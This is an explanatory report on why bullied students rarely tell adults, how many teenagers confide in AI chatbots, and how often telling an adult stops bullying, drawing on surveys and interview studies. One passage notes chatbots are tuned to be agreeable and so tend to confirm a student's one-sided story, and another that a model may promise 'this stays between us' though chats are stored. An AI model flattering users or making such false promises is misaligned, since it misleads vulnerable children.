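# Why bullied students avoid telling adults, and when an AI chatbot should press them to

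## What is bullying, and why would a student tell a chatbot about it?

Bullying is repeated, intentional harm, in person or online, by a person or group with more power than the target. An accidental elbow in a crowded corridor is not bullying because it lacks intent, and a single cruel remark does not qualify because it is not repeated. A fight between two students who are equally strong and equally popular lacks the imbalance of power. That imbalance is the easiest element to overlook, because power among teenagers can come from numbers, popularity or having an embarrassing photo of the target, as well as from physical strength.

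Two friends who fall out over a group project and trade insults for an afternoon are having a quarrel, which they can probably settle by talking. It becomes bullying if one of them then recruits six classmates and the seven post a mocking picture of the other every morning for a month. Telling the targeted student to talk it out would then mean sending them to bargain with seven people who have little reason to stop.

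Researchers call telling someone about bullying, usually an adult, disclosure. Many students never disclose it, and some of them now describe what is happening to an AI chatbot, a program such as ChatGPT that replies to typed messages in everyday language. A student's first account of the bullying, which used to go to a friend, a helpline or a school counselor, can therefore go to a chatbot and the company that runs it.

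### How common bullying is

About 19 percent of US students aged 12 to 18 reported being bullied during school in 2021–22, and 44 percent of those students had told an adult at school. These figures come from *Student Bullying* (2024), a summary of survey results by NCES, the federal education statistics agency. By the definition above, 19 percent is too high, because the survey counted insults, rumors, threats, exclusion and similar acts without requiring repetition or unequal power. Of the students it counted, 32 percent reported bullying on only one day of the school year. Excluding them leaves about 13 percent of all students, some of whom may have been fighting with equals.

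Students mostly reported verbal or social bullying. Thirteen percent of all students said they had been the subject of rumors and 12 percent said they had been insulted or called names, while 5 percent said they had been pushed, tripped or spat on. Among bullied students, 22 percent said it had happened online or by text. Reported bullying falls with age, from 27 percent of sixth-graders, who are mostly 11 or 12, to 15 percent of twelfth-graders.

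The federal Bureau of Justice Statistics has since published newer school figures in *Victimization At and Away From School Among Students Ages 12 to 18* (2026), but they cover theft and violence (27 incidents at school per 1,000 students in 2024), not bullying. UNESCO, the United Nations education agency, estimated in *Behind the Numbers* (2019) that peers had bullied nearly one in three students worldwide at least once in the previous month. The American bullying survey covered a different period and used different questions, so comparing the two figures does not show that American schools have less bullying.

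### How many teenagers confide in chatbots

Surveys on teenagers and chatbots produce figures from 5 to 72 percent, and much of the variation comes from asking about different things. General use is the least informative measure, because it includes students who ask ChatGPT about photosynthesis but confide nothing. *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 1,458 American teenagers aged 13 to 17 in the autumn of 2025, found that 64 percent used chatbots, mainly to look things up (57 percent), to get help with schoolwork (54 percent) or for fun (47 percent).

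Estimates of how many teenagers use chatbots for companionship depend heavily on how the question is worded. Common Sense Media's *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions*, from July 2025, gave the often-repeated figure of 72 percent, but a few months later McClain and colleagues found that only 16 percent of teenagers used chatbots for casual conversation. Common Sense Media had defined companions as "digital friends or characters you can text or talk with whenever you want", and general tools such as ChatGPT and Claude could qualify, according to Axios' *Teens flock to companion bots despite risks* (2025). Respondents were supposed to leave out homework helpers and tools that just answer questions, according to a presentation of the survey by Michael Robb, but one evening of role-play with a fictional character was enough to count. More tellingly, about a third of the companion users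 in the same survey, or roughly a quarter of all teenagers, had chosen to discuss something important or serious with the software instead of with a person.

Advice about feelings comes closest to what a bullied student might want. Three recent American surveys measured it:

- McClain and colleagues found that 12 percent of 13- to 17-year-olds had used a chatbot for emotional support or advice.
- McBain, Cantor and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents*, a study by researchers at RAND, Harvard, Brown and elsewhere, found that 19.2 percent of people aged 12 to 21 had asked a chatbot for mental health advice. A year earlier the share was 13.1 percent, according to RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026).
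- Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens, 2026* (2026) found that 37 percent of AI users aged 9 to 17 had discussed their feelings or personal problems with AI, or about 32 percent of all children that age.

Differences in wording and age help explain the gaps. A fifteen-year-old who complained to ChatGPT about a friend has discussed a personal problem, but she might not say that she had sought "emotional support". RAND asked about help when feeling sad, angry, nervous or stressed, and its sample included young adults. The odds of use were more than three times as high at 18 to 21 as at 12 to 14. For minors alone, the share who have used a chatbot in these ways is somewhere between an eighth and a third, depending on the question. Surveys elsewhere found similar shares. The Youth Endowment Fund, a charity that works against youth violence, found that 25 percent of teenagers in England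 and Wales had used a chatbot for mental health support in the past year. In New Zealand, Netsafe (2026) found that 30 percent of the young people it surveyed had used AI for advice or emotional support.

In the RAND study, 63 percent of those who had asked a chatbot for mental health advice had told nobody that they used it, though they may have told someone about the problem itself. A girl may have talked to her mother about her anxiety for months and never mentioned the chatbot. She may have a reason to keep quiet about it, since McClain and colleagues found that 58 percent of parents were not OK with their teenager getting emotional support from one. Click2Houston's *Nearly 1 in 5 US teens and young adults have sought mental* (2026) reported that 28 percent of the users in the RAND study had told a friend about the chatbot and 16.4 percent had told a trusted adult. The RAND percentages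 are based only on these users, probably fewer than 200 of the 1,009 respondents, so each could be off by several points.

### Where bullied students come in

The closest figure on this subject comes from *As AI becomes part of kids’ response to online harm* (2026), by Thorn, a nonprofit that works against child sexual abuse. Among American minors who said that someone had bullied them or made them uncomfortable online, 7 percent had asked a chatbot for advice about it, compared with 15 percent after an online sexual interaction. The 7 percent is a rough guide at best, because it combines bullying with discomfort and excludes bullying that happened only in person. But it is consistent with what children told Common Sense Media about whom they would turn to first with their feelings: 56 percent named a trusted adult, 32 percent a friend and 5 percent a chatbot.

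Most bullied students do not tell a chatbot about it. Those who do may be the ones with the fewest alternatives. In the Common Sense Media survey, the share who would go to a chatbot first rose to 14 percent among children who often felt lonely. Among AI users in that survey, 48 percent of those who found it hard to make friends had discussed feelings or personal problems with AI, compared with 31 percent of those who did not find it hard. MindSite News' *1 in 8 Youth Turn to AI for Mental Health* described a survey of 1,340 people aged 13 to 24 by the research company Surgo Health, in which bullied and cyberbullied young people were among the heaviest users of AI. In England and Wales, the Youth Endowment Fund found that 38 percent of teenage victims of serious violence had used chatbots for mental health support, compared with 25 percent of teenagers overall. None of these surveys shows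 whether young people turn to chatbots because of their troubles or whether heavy use makes those troubles worse, and both could be true.

There is little evidence about why young people confide in chatbots. Thorn's *Young people are turning to AI after online harm* (2026) suggests that chatbots may feel immediate, private and nonjudgmental, but acknowledges that its survey did not ask about motives. McBain and colleagues, quoted in Psychiatric News' *One in Five Adolescents Uses Chatbots for Mental Health Advice*, similarly guessed that a chatbot may let a young person avoid the stigma of telling adults or peers. In a British study reported by The Decoder, 23 percent of vulnerable children, meaning those with special educational needs or health problems, said they used chatbots because they had no one else to talk to. Chatbots are also available at night. In an essay on teenagers and AI,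 the clinicians Moore, Kelly and Dvir give the example of a girl who cannot sleep at two in the morning and does not want to wake her parents.

### What the chatbot has to go on

A chatbot has only the student's side of the story and no way to get anyone else's, though it can ask questions and draw on general writing about bullying. If the student describes the quarrel over the group project as "everyone is bullying me", the chatbot has no other account to check that against. Moore and colleagues add that companies tune chatbots to be agreeable, which makes them more likely to confirm a one-sided story.

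The student's age is often a guess. ChatGPT, which more children named as their most-used AI tool than any other, works without an account, as Common Sense Media noted, and 26 percent of young AI users reach AI on a shared family device. In July 2025, Axios reported, OpenAI required users to be 13 and Anthropic required them to be 18, yet Common Sense Media found that 58 percent of 9- to 12-year-olds had used a chatbot. According to Thorn's *Youth Perspectives on Online Safety, 2025* (2026), 47 percent of minors had used an app, website or platform while under its minimum age, and 63 percent of those had given a fake birthday or lied about their age. Bullying is most common in the sixth to eighth grades, so a bullied sixth-grader who uses a chatbot may well be younger than its rules allow.

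The chatbot also cannot see the school, so it cannot tell whether the counselor is any good, whether the vice principal ignored the last three complaints, or whether one of the bullies is the coach's son. Worst of all, it cannot check whether an adult is safe to tell. "Tell your parents" is sensible advice for most children, but the Surgo Health survey found that the heaviest AI users included young people whose parents put them down and young people who had experienced violence at home. That advice is therefore most likely to go wrong for the young people who use chatbots most.

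### The model and the company

The word "chatbot" can refer to both a model and the company that runs it. The model is the software that writes each reply a student reads, such as "that sounds really hard, do you want to tell me more?" The company stores the conversations and decides what else happens to them. If an employee later reads the exchange, or someone calls the police, that is the company's action, and the model may have no part in it and no record of it.

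The distinction matters most for promises. Moore and colleagues warn that chats are neither private nor legally privileged, and that companies may store them, train future models on them or have people review them. A model that writes "this stays between us" is promising something the company has not agreed to. The company can send a parental alert, a message telling a parent that it found a serious concern, only if the parent has a linked account. The psychologist Jacqueline Nesi points out in Alaska Public Media's *Teens are having disturbing interactions with chatbots* that parental controls in general depend on the child having their own account.

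### Three aims that can conflict

In an invented case, a thirteen-year-old tells a chatbot late at night that three older boys keep filming him in the changing room and posting the clips. He has told no one else, and he adds that he has been thinking lately about how to get back at them.

One aim is to get him adult help, because a chatbot cannot move a locker, take down a clip or suspend anybody. The adult must be a trusted adult, meaning someone he believes will listen and act sensibly, who need not be a parent or a teacher. He may fear retaliation, which is further harm from the boys or their friends because he told. A teacher is also a mandated reporter, someone the law requires to report suspected child abuse or neglect, so if he confides in one, a passing remark about his father's temper could lead to an inquiry he did not ask for.

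Another aim is to keep him talking. A first reply that only sends him to his parents may end the conversation, and he has told no one else. Counselors handle this with conditional confidentiality, a promise to keep what a young person says private except in stated cases of serious danger. Whether a chatbot can honestly make the same promise depends on what its company does with chats.

The last aim is to protect people from violence, including the three boys. His remark about making them pay could be leakage, which means telling others, directly or by hints, of an intention to do violence. Far more often, such a remark is just anger. Schools and police tell the two apart through threat assessment, a structured inquiry into whether a person who made a threat intends to carry it out and is preparing to do so. A warning about someone who posed no danger is a false alarm, and it harms the person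 named. In some places therapists have a duty to warn, which legally requires them to take steps to protect people whom a client seriously threatens. How far anything similar binds an AI company is a separate legal question.

The aims conflict over outside escalation, which means passing a concern to someone outside the chat, such as a parent, a school or the police, whether or not the user agrees. If the company escalates and the boy had no plan, he and the friends he tells learn that confiding brought an officer to the door. Staying silent protects his privacy, but the three boys could be hurt if he did have a plan. Even getting him help and preventing violence can conflict, since adults who first hear of him as a possible attacker may never deal with the clips.

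## How many bullied students tell an adult, and why do the rest stay silent?

In 2021–22, 44 percent of bullied American students said they had told an adult at school. The figure comes from a single yes-or-no question in the Bureau of Justice Statistics' *2022 School Crime Supplement*, the questionnaire used to produce the national bullying figures: "Did you tell a teacher or some other adult at school about being bullied?"

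The question doesn't cover telling a parent, so a girl who told only her mother counts as a no. Strictly, she should answer no even if her mother then phoned the principal, because she didn't tell the school herself. The share of bullied students who told no adult at all is therefore probably well below the remaining 56 percent, but the interviewers didn't ask about it. A boy who mentioned one incident out of twenty to a coach would count as a yes, even if the coach shrugged it off. Some students may also have answered within a parent's hearing, which could matter to a child who has been hiding the bullying at home. The form has a box at the end for recording whether an adult from the household was present.

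### Where "57 percent" comes from

The figure people usually repeat is 57 percent, from the title of a web page by PACER Teens Against Bullying, *Did you know that 57 percent of children who are bullied do not report it?* It is the remainder after the 43 percent of bullied students who, according to the page, had notified an adult at school. PACER credits the 43 percent to NCES and the year 2016, which most likely means *Student Reports for Bullying* (2016), the official report on the 2015 round of the same survey.

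The subtraction is correct, but the headline omits the words "at school", so it counts children who told only their parents among those who "do not report it". The age of the figure matters less, because the rate has barely changed, from 45.7 percent in 2019 to 44.2 percent in 2021–22, still the latest year on the NCES bullying page.

Other versions contain other mistakes. A different PACER page says that 44.2 percent of students notified "a trusted adult", though the students had said only that the adult worked at their school. The DC Office of the Student Advocate's *Bullying*, a fact sheet from Washington, puts the share who notify adults at only 20 to 30 percent and names no survey for it. (The same sheet has a 57 percent of its own, but that one is about how often bullying stops within ten seconds when a bystander steps in.)

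### Which students tell someone at school

Rates vary widely around the averages. The rates below come from two NCES tables, *Among students ages 12–18 who reported being bullied during school* for 2021–22 and *Among students ages 12-18 who reported being bullied at school* (2021) for 2019.

| Bullied students | Year | Told an adult at school |
|---|---|---|
| In person only | 2021–22 | 44.4% |
| Online or by text only | 2021–22 | 31.2% |
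| Both in person and online | 2021–22 | 51.6% |
| By one person | 2021–22 | 37.5% |
| By several people acting as a team | 2021–22 | 55.0% |
| Neither repeated nor by someone more powerful | 2021–22 | 31.8% |
| Both repeated and by someone more powerful | 2021–22 | 49.1% |
| Girls | 2019 | 46.3% |
| Boys | 2019 | 44.9% |
| Seventh grade | 2019 | 57.3% |
| Twelfth grade | 2019 | 27.9% |
| On one day in the school year | 2019 | 35.3% |
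| On more than ten days | 2019 | 60.1% |

The most useful figure here is 49.1 percent, which is for students who faced both repeated mistreatment and an imbalance of power. That comes close to bullying in the strict sense, and about half of these students told an adult at school. The overall figure also includes students who kept quiet about smaller things, such as a single insult from an equal, and letting that go is not necessarily unwise.

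Students are more likely to tell an adult when the bullying is worse, by almost every measure in the tables. The invented changing-room case has nearly every feature associated with a high rate of telling: several bullies working together, repetition, and humiliation both in person and online. Even so, 45 percent of students whose bullies acted as a team and 40 percent of those bullied on more than ten days had told no adult at school.

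Students may wait until the bullying gets bad enough before they tell someone. More days of bullying also give them more chances to tell, and in some cases telling may have come first and made the bullying last longer. A one-time survey cannot distinguish between these explanations.

Older bullied students are less likely to tell an adult. In 2019, around half or more of bullied students in each of the three middle-school grades had told one, compared with 28 to 44 percent in the high-school grades. The rate barely differed by sex but varied considerably by ethnicity. Among bullied Black students, 61 percent had told an adult at school, compared with 47 percent of white and 35 percent of Hispanic students. That gap is too wide to be due to chance, but the tables don't explain it.

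### Friends, parents or teachers

Surveys that ask about every kind of listener, including friends and siblings, find that many more bullied students tell someone. *Prevalence, characteristics, and emotional effects of school bullying among Grade 5–6 students* (Srimekarat, Buathong and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 291 children, mostly about 11 years old, at one public and one private school in Hat Yai, southern Thailand. Of the 207 who reported being bullied and said whether they had told anyone, 170 had told someone and 37 had told no one. Among the same 207, 150 (72 percent) had told a friend, 102 (49 percent) a parent or guardian, 81 (39 percent) a sibling, 62 (30 percent) their class teacher and 21 (10 percent) another adult at school.

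Srimekarat and colleagues report lower percentages, such as 21 percent for class teachers, because they divide by all 291 children, including those who said they had not been bullied.

The American question asks only about adults at school, so it would have counted just 30 to 40 percent of these children as having told an adult. The exact share depends on how many told both a class teacher and another member of staff. When parents are included, at least 49 percent had told an adult, and the share could be as high as 82 percent. The study covered only two city schools, so its results can't represent Thailand as a whole, and about a third of the eligible children did not take part.

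Teenagers in England were more reluctant. *Understanding Alternative Bullying Perspectives Through Research Engagement With Young People* (O'Brien, 2019) combines one review with three of O'Brien's own studies, two of which young people helped to design. In a study of cyberbullying with 490 participants, just under half sought support if bullying worried or affected them, and most of those went to their parents. Students at a private day and boarding school were less likely to seek support, and those who did mostly went to teachers. This may be because boarders see their teachers every day and their parents perhaps once a month. O'Brien reports that, across the studies, most young people had told nobody.

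The Thai children were younger than the English students and were answering about all bullying, including mild bullying, which may explain the apparent contradiction between the Hat Yai and English results. The American figures also show that a few years of age can make a large difference.

In *To seek or not to seek*, Huang, Lu and Chui (2026) interviewed ten bullied students aged about 14 in Gansu, a province in northwestern China. Again, more students had told friends than teachers. Eight had told close friends and, according to the paper's text, four had turned to teachers. Two of those four had done so only through their parents or classmates, so they might have had to answer no to the question as worded in the American survey.

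### Fear of making it worse

The most familiar reason for silence is fear of retaliation. Several of the English students in O'Brien's studies gave this reason, and one girl was scared that the bullies "will do more" if she told. The fear makes sense. If only three boys and their target saw what happened, the boys will know who told when a teacher confronts them, even if the teacher doesn't mention a name.

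Anna, one of the students in Gansu, told Huang and colleagues that an older student had threatened to corner her outside the school gate. Her friends urged her to tell her class teacher, and she did. He said the girls would not dare to hurt her, and that she could call the police if they did. When she left the school, they slapped her in the face. A few days later they threatened her again, and this time she didn't tell the teacher, partly because telling him had been useless and partly because she feared the bullies would take revenge if matters escalated.

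Her account also shows why the reasons for silence are hard to rank. Fear of the bullies and doubts about the teacher were linked, since retaliation is frightening mainly when nobody will prevent it.

### Doubts about adults

Students worry that adults will do too little or too much. All ten students in Gansu feared a bad response, such as an adult brushing them off, a teacher intervening clumsily or a parent taking over. In Hat Yai, 32 percent of the children thought that teachers did little or nothing to counter bullying. One English boy believed that his school denied having any bullying to look good to Ofsted, the government's school inspectors.

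Some of the doubt comes from what students have seen. Li and Hesketh (2021), in *Experiences and Perspectives of Traditional Bullying and Cyberbullying Among Adolescents*, interviewed 41 students aged 12 to 16 in three other parts of China, some of them bullies or bystanders. Most of the victims had not told parents or teachers. One boy described two top students who regularly bullied a classmate. When the classmate finally reported it, the head teacher did nothing. The boy believed this was because the teacher naturally sided with good students.

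Some students have the opposite worry, that they will lose control of what happens next. A 12-year-old boy told Li and Hesketh that he had kept quiet at home because his parents would go to the head teacher, and then his classmates would hate him. He might have welcomed his parents' sympathy, but he could not get it without their involving the school. The Anti-Bullying Centre in Ireland says that a child who turns to an adult just wants the bullying to stop, and often does not want the bully to get into trouble. An adult who starts with punishment may therefore not be giving the child the help they wanted.

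### Would students tell if they knew it would work?

In the last of three studies with English students aged 12 to 16, reported in *Perceived barriers that prevent high school students seeking help from teachers*, Boulton and colleagues (2017) tested whether doubts about adults fully explain why students stay silent. If they do, students should readily tell a teacher who is certain to succeed.

In the first study, researchers asked 411 students an open-ended question about why someone might not tell a teacher about being bullied. Students often mentioned three expected consequences of telling: disapproval from other students, feeling weak or undermined, and losing the chance to deal with the bullying on their own.

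Reasons that come easily to mind may have little influence on what students do, so in the second study the researchers asked 297 students how strongly they believed these things would happen to them personally. A substantial proportion did, and these beliefs predicted whether students intended to tell a teacher if someone bullied them.

In their third study, Boulton and colleagues asked 231 students to consider a teacher who would stop the bullying. They found that the same consequences would still keep many of the students from telling.

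That is the most important result on why students stay silent, because it separates two kinds of reason that are usually mixed together. A teacher who really does stop the bullying removes students' fear that nothing will be done and most of their fear of retaliation. The students who still would not tell must have had other reasons, which the first two studies indicate were concerns about their standing with other students and their opinion of themselves. Students might therefore report only part of the bullying even at a school that had become very good at stopping it.

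However, the studies measured intentions, and students may misjudge what they would do. A boy who says he would never tell might feel differently after three months of name-calling. The higher rates of telling among American students bullied on many days fit that possibility. The studies also asked students to imagine a teacher who was certain to succeed. Few students have met such an adult, and some may have answered with their own teachers in mind.

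### Being called a snitch

Luke Roberts, then a PhD candidate at Cambridge, ran focus groups on bullying in schools and described them in Tes (2018), a British magazine for teachers. Teenagers kept bringing up the words "snake" and "snitch" unprompted. They feared the label partly because bullies punish snitches, as he had expected, but their biggest worry was that their own friends would stop trusting them and leave them out. Many insisted that they must never tell an adult, however serious the harm.

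A teacher can help with a threat from bullies by watching the corridor or separating two students at lunch, but cannot make friends keep confiding in a student they consider an informer. A student whom bullies have already cut off from most of the class may value the two or three remaining friends more than an end to the bullying.

Staff at the schools, by contrast, were sure that very few students would keep bullying from an adult, although they conceded that it depended on which adult was available. Roberts suspects that zero-tolerance policies help hide the problem, because frightened students report nothing and the school takes the lack of reports as proof that its policy works. His article gives no count of students or schools, so it is better evidence that this way of thinking exists than of how common it is.

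English students told O'Brien much the same. One girl expected everyone to talk behind her back and hate her if she reported bullying, and a boy worried about his other friendships.

Boulton and colleagues found that participants did not report disliking students who told a teacher about bullying. Many teenagers may therefore be staying silent for fear of disapproval that most of their classmates do not feel. But people often answer questionnaires more kindly than they behave, and a bully's friends can make a boy miserable by hissing "snitch" whenever he walks past, even if the rest of the class thinks no worse of him for telling.

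### Shame and self-reliance

Telling an adult also means admitting to being unable to cope. Six of the ten students in Gansu said that asking for help clashed with how they wanted others to see them. David, the only one who had told nobody, was a class monitor, a tall boy and a big brother. He thought that going to the class teacher would make him "seem incompetent", and he did not want to become a problem for the teacher he was supposed to help as monitor.

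Huang and colleagues write that the boys they interviewed felt more strongly than the girls that they should deal with bullying alone, and connect this with ideas about masculinity. They may be partly right. If such ideas had much effect on telling in general, American boys should tell less often than American girls, but the 2019 rates were within two percentage points of each other. Perhaps girls have other, equally strong reasons not to tell. Huang and colleagues interviewed only five boys, all in one province, which is too few to settle the question.

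Students who want to handle bullying themselves are not always hiding shame. Adolescents are supposed to be learning to handle their own problems, and ignoring mild teasing or laughing it off sometimes works. But they can keep doing this long after it has stopped working. One English girl told O'Brien that she usually kept bullying to herself and regretted it, and a boy said he had hardened to it over time, which he may have seen as a good thing.

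Other students stay silent because they do not think there is anything to report. deLara (2012), in *Why Adolescents Don't Disclose Incidents of Bullying and Harassment*, studied how American adolescents explained their silence and found seven themes. Four match reasons already described: helplessness, concern about inappropriate adult action, self-reliance and shame. Two others were that bullying is everywhere and that students define it differently from adults. A 14-year-old Chinese boy told Li and Hesketh that he did not report bullying because it was "really common". In England, O'Brien's students argued at length about where banter ends and bullying begins, and many thought that an isolated insult did not count. A student whose classmates insult him every day may therefore honestly answer no when asked "are you being bullied?"

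deLara's last theme was "parental omniscience", presumably the belief that parents already know. A boy who believes that has no reason to tell his mother anything, and he may take her silence for indifference when she has simply noticed nothing. The study gives a range of explanations without showing how many teenagers hold each one, but this theme is a useful addition, because few adults would think to correct a belief that they have no idea their child holds.

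### Protecting parents, phones and secrets

Some students keep quiet to avoid worrying a parent. A 16-year-old girl told Li and Hesketh that her teachers were busy and that her mother would worry. This motive is different from distrust, and it can be strongest when parent and child are close. A girl who has watched her mother struggle through a divorce or an illness may decide not to add to her troubles.

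In Gansu, two students avoided telling their parents about being bullied because their parents cared so much about schoolwork. Rose expected her mother to blame her for paying attention to such things when she should have been studying, so she told her grandmother, who had looked after her since she was little. Huang and colleagues think this barrier may matter particularly in China, where families see education as the main way to get ahead. It probably also exists elsewhere when parents ask their children only about grades.

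Telling an adult may also force a student to reveal something unrelated to the bullying or to give something up, such as her phone. According to the Anti-Bullying Centre, adults often respond to online bullying by telling the target to stay off the app. The Centre objects that she has done nothing wrong and that the rumors and fake profiles continue without her. A teenager who expects to lose her phone has good reason to hide the messages on it, since she would also lose contact with her friends.

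It is unclear how many students stay silent for this reason. It is not among deLara's seven themes or the three common answers that Boulton and colleagues collected, although neither study was specifically about online bullying. The low American rate for students bullied only online, 31 percent, could be partly due to phones, but it could also be because students thought that the internet was none of the school's business. In many of the schools that Li and Hesketh visited, phones were forbidden but students smuggled them in, so anyone who reported a cruel message received during class would have to admit to having a phone.

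Telling an adult can be much riskier for lesbian, gay, bisexual and transgender students. To report that classmates shout anti-gay insults, a gay boy has to repeat the insults, and the teacher may wonder whether they are true. If the teacher then calls his parents and explains what the bullying was about, the school has revealed his sexuality to his family without his consent. He might be willing to report the shoving but not the insults. The effect of this risk on telling is hard to measure with the American survey. According to PACER's summary, about 9 percent of bullied students thought the bullying was related to their sexual orientation, but the supplement does not ask students about their own orientation, and NCES does not give separate rates of telling for this group.

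Anna had a smaller version of the same problem. After her mother found out she had a boyfriend and made her break up with him, Anna stopped telling her parents anything about herself. An argument with a parent about something else can keep a child from telling them about bullying years later.

For some students, the problem is which adults they could tell. A 13-year-old whose parents had moved to the city for work told Li and Hesketh that teachers never cared about migrant children like him. His parents complained to the school, which did not help, and they sent him to learn martial arts. Other Chinese students said the worst bullies were student cadres, high-achieving students who are given authority over the class by teachers. In an earlier survey by the same researchers, 26 percent of participants said a cadre had bullied them at some time. If these students told the teacher, they would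 be complaining to the person who gave the bully that authority.

### How the decision unfolds

The reasons listed so far don't explain why the same student might stay silent in October and tell an adult in January. Huang and colleagues used their ten interviews to build a four-part model of how this decision develops over time. Jason, a boy whose classmates called him names, went through all four parts.

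After the first few incidents, all ten students began by coping in their own ways. Nine used passive methods, such as avoiding the bullies, putting up with them or ignoring them, and four stood up to them in some way. Most also tried to manage their feelings, for example by distracting themselves. Jason took deep breaths and ignored what people said. How students cope can change the bullying, sometimes for the worse. Another boy, Dawson, took the first insults for jokes and pretended not to hear, and more and more classmates joined in.

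While they cope, students weigh the benefits of telling against the fears already described. Six hoped a parent or teacher would stop the bullies, five wanted comfort and three wanted advice. They judge how telling is likely to turn out more from everyday life than from anything an adult has said about bullying. Jack talked with his parents nearly every day and they usually had suggestions, so he assumed they could help with the bullying too. At first Jason thought his parents could probably stop the name-calling, but it was "not a big deal", and running to them over something minor would have made him feel useless.

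At the same time, students judge whether things have gone far enough to justify outside help. According to Huang and colleagues, they have to cross at least one of three thresholds before they tell:

- **Excessive psychological distress.** Six students told when they could no longer bear it. Nina had nightmares about the bullies and panicked when she got to school.
- **Severe or persistent bullying.** Three told when they thought the bullying was getting out of control.
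- **The existence of external support.** Five or six told after somebody else had made a move. (The paper's text and its table differ by one here.) Nina's mother found her crying and asked what was wrong, and Anna's friends walked her to the teachers' office.

A student who sees great risk in telling will put up with more bullying before she does it, but a sudden escalation can push her to tell despite the risks. The insults Jason faced became more frequent and harsher until he felt he couldn't handle them. Being unable to cope no longer seemed like a personal failing, and he told his parents.

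Under the first two thresholds, distress and severity, things have to get worse for the student before she gets help. The third, a question from someone who has noticed, can prompt her to tell earlier, and it hurts her pride less because she does not have to start the conversation.

Last, students judge the response they get and take it into account when deciding whether to tell someone again. Jason's mother phoned the class teacher at once, the name-calling stopped, and he concluded that he could rely on his parents. Ryan's friend, the class monitor, told everyone in an online group to stop insulting Ryan. Some of them carried on, but Ryan was still grateful that somebody had stood up for him. Dawson's friends complained that he kept going on about it, and his mother asked why he blamed others when he had not done well himself, so he stopped going to her for support.

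The ten interviews show that some students reason in these ways, and suggest how the reasons connect. Nine of the students later reviewed the themes and agreed with them. But the interviews cannot show how common these reasons are, even in Gansu. All ten students lived with both parents and attended city schools, and the researchers left out anyone with severe symptoms of depression or anxiety, for whom the decision may be very different. Seven other eligible students did not take part, possibly because they or their parents did not want to talk about the bullying.

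The bigger weakness is that nine of the ten students had told somebody, so the model of how students come to speak draws on only one who never did. Researchers can easily find a threshold that students crossed before telling, but they can't tell from this sample how many others crossed it and stayed silent. Finding out would require following a large number of bullied students over time, including those who never tell. Huang and colleagues also asked only about people the students knew offline, and they say confiding online may work differently.

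## Does telling an adult stop the bullying?

Students who tell a teacher often see less bullying afterwards, but only about a quarter say it stopped completely. Others notice no change, and some say telling made things worse. The figures vary widely depending on who is asking and how long ago the teacher stepped in.

### What 223 students said happened next

Rigby (2020), in *How Teachers Deal with Cases of Bullying at School*, used a survey of students aged 8 to 16 at 25 Australian schools. Among those who had faced bullying in the past year, 41 percent of boys and 36 percent of girls had asked a teacher for help. The survey asked them what happened to the bullying over the next few weeks, and 223 gave usable answers:

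| What happened to the bullying | Students | Share |
|---|---|---|
| It stopped | 65 | 29.1% |
| It was reduced | 88 | 39.5% |
| It stayed the same | 53 | 23.8% |
| It got worse | 17 | 7.6% |

Rigby reports that 67 percent saw some improvement, though the figures in his table add up to 68.6 percent. The schools volunteered for the survey, so they may handle bullying better than most.

Telling an adult had worse results for students whom the bullying had made especially angry, upset, sad or frightened. Results were also worse the more often a group had bullied the student, but how often a single student had done so made no clear difference. A teacher dealing with a group has to change the behavior of several students who encourage each other, and may wrongly accuse one who hardly took part. Students are also more likely to report group bullying, so teachers probably hear about a larger share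 of the hardest cases than of easier ones.

The link with distress is harder to interpret because students described their feelings and the outcome in the same questionnaire. Those whose bullying continued may remember the early weeks as more upsetting than they were. Rigby's five factors, which also included age and sex, together explained only about a fifth of the variation in outcomes, so they are a poor guide to what will happen to any one student.

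According to the students, 64 percent of teachers told the bullies to stop, 63 percent advised the victim on what to do, and 60 percent got the bullies to apologize. Schools suspended a bully in 17 percent of cases and informed the police in 6 percent. Rigby does not report which of these actions worked best.

### Why schools report more success than victims

Schools' own accounts are much more cheerful. Rigby cites English school records in which bullying stopped or decreased in 87 percent of cases, an Australian survey in which teachers put the figure at 77 percent, and a Finnish study that found 98 percent. The average is close to 90 percent. For victims' reports, Rigby's rough average is 50 percent. These are the other student surveys he lists:

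| Survey | Better | Unchanged | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia, 1998 | 49% | 43% | 8% |
| England, 2000 | 55% | 28% | 16% |
| Australia, 2002 | 42% | 39% | 18% |
| Netherlands, 2005 | 49% | 34% | 17% |
| United States, 2011 | 34% | 37% | 29% |
| Germany, 2019 | 66% | 30% | 4% |

The German survey is not quite comparable, because most of the students who answered had only watched the bullying, and the figures leave out the 17 percent who did not know how it ended.

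Teachers may overestimate how often they stop bullying. They can't see group chats, and when a student gives up on them and stops complaining, they can't tell this from the bullying having stopped. School records also probably cover the cases the school acted on, while surveys of victims include students who mentioned the bullying to a teacher and were dismissed.

That can't be the whole explanation, because the 98 percent figure from Finland is based on victims' answers. Their schools were testing KiVa, an antibullying program that most Finnish schools later adopted. About two weeks after the school had talked to the bullies, a teacher met with each victim and asked whether the bullying had stopped.

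The results were less impressive in anonymous questionnaires at the end of the school year. *Interventions That Failed* (Johander, Turunen and colleagues, 2023) analyzed answers collected from 2011 to 2016 from 57,835 students at KiVa schools who had been bullied and had adults try to stop it. Only 73 percent said the bullying had decreased or stopped.

Victims answered both times, so the difference must have some other cause. A child may not want to tell a teacher to her face that her efforts failed. Bullies who know that the school will check on them in two weeks may behave until then. The schools in the original trial had also just had training, and may have followed the program more carefully than schools did later. The studies cannot show how much each of these mattered, but the anonymous figures are more useful to a student deciding whether to tell, because she has to get through the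 whole school year.

### What 100 students who tell might expect

American students reported worse results than Australian ones. In 2009–10, Stan Davis, a school counselor, and Charisse Nixon, a psychologist, surveyed more than 13,000 students in grades 5 to 12 for their Youth Voice Project. *What Students Say About Bullying* (2011), their article for the educators' association ASCD, focuses on nearly 3,000 who said that others had hit, threatened, excluded or emotionally hurt them at least twice in the past month. The table shows how things turned out for every 100 students who tried each response, leaving out those who saw no change.

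| What the student did | Things got better | Things got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Told an adult at school | 38 | 27 |
| Told an adult at home | 37 | 16 |
| Told a friend | 36 | 15 |
| Pretended not to be bothered | 28 | 22 |
| Told the bullies how it felt | 25 | 32 |
| Told the bullies to stop | 22 | 32 |

(Rigby's table has slightly different figures for telling an adult at school, 34 better and 29 worse.)

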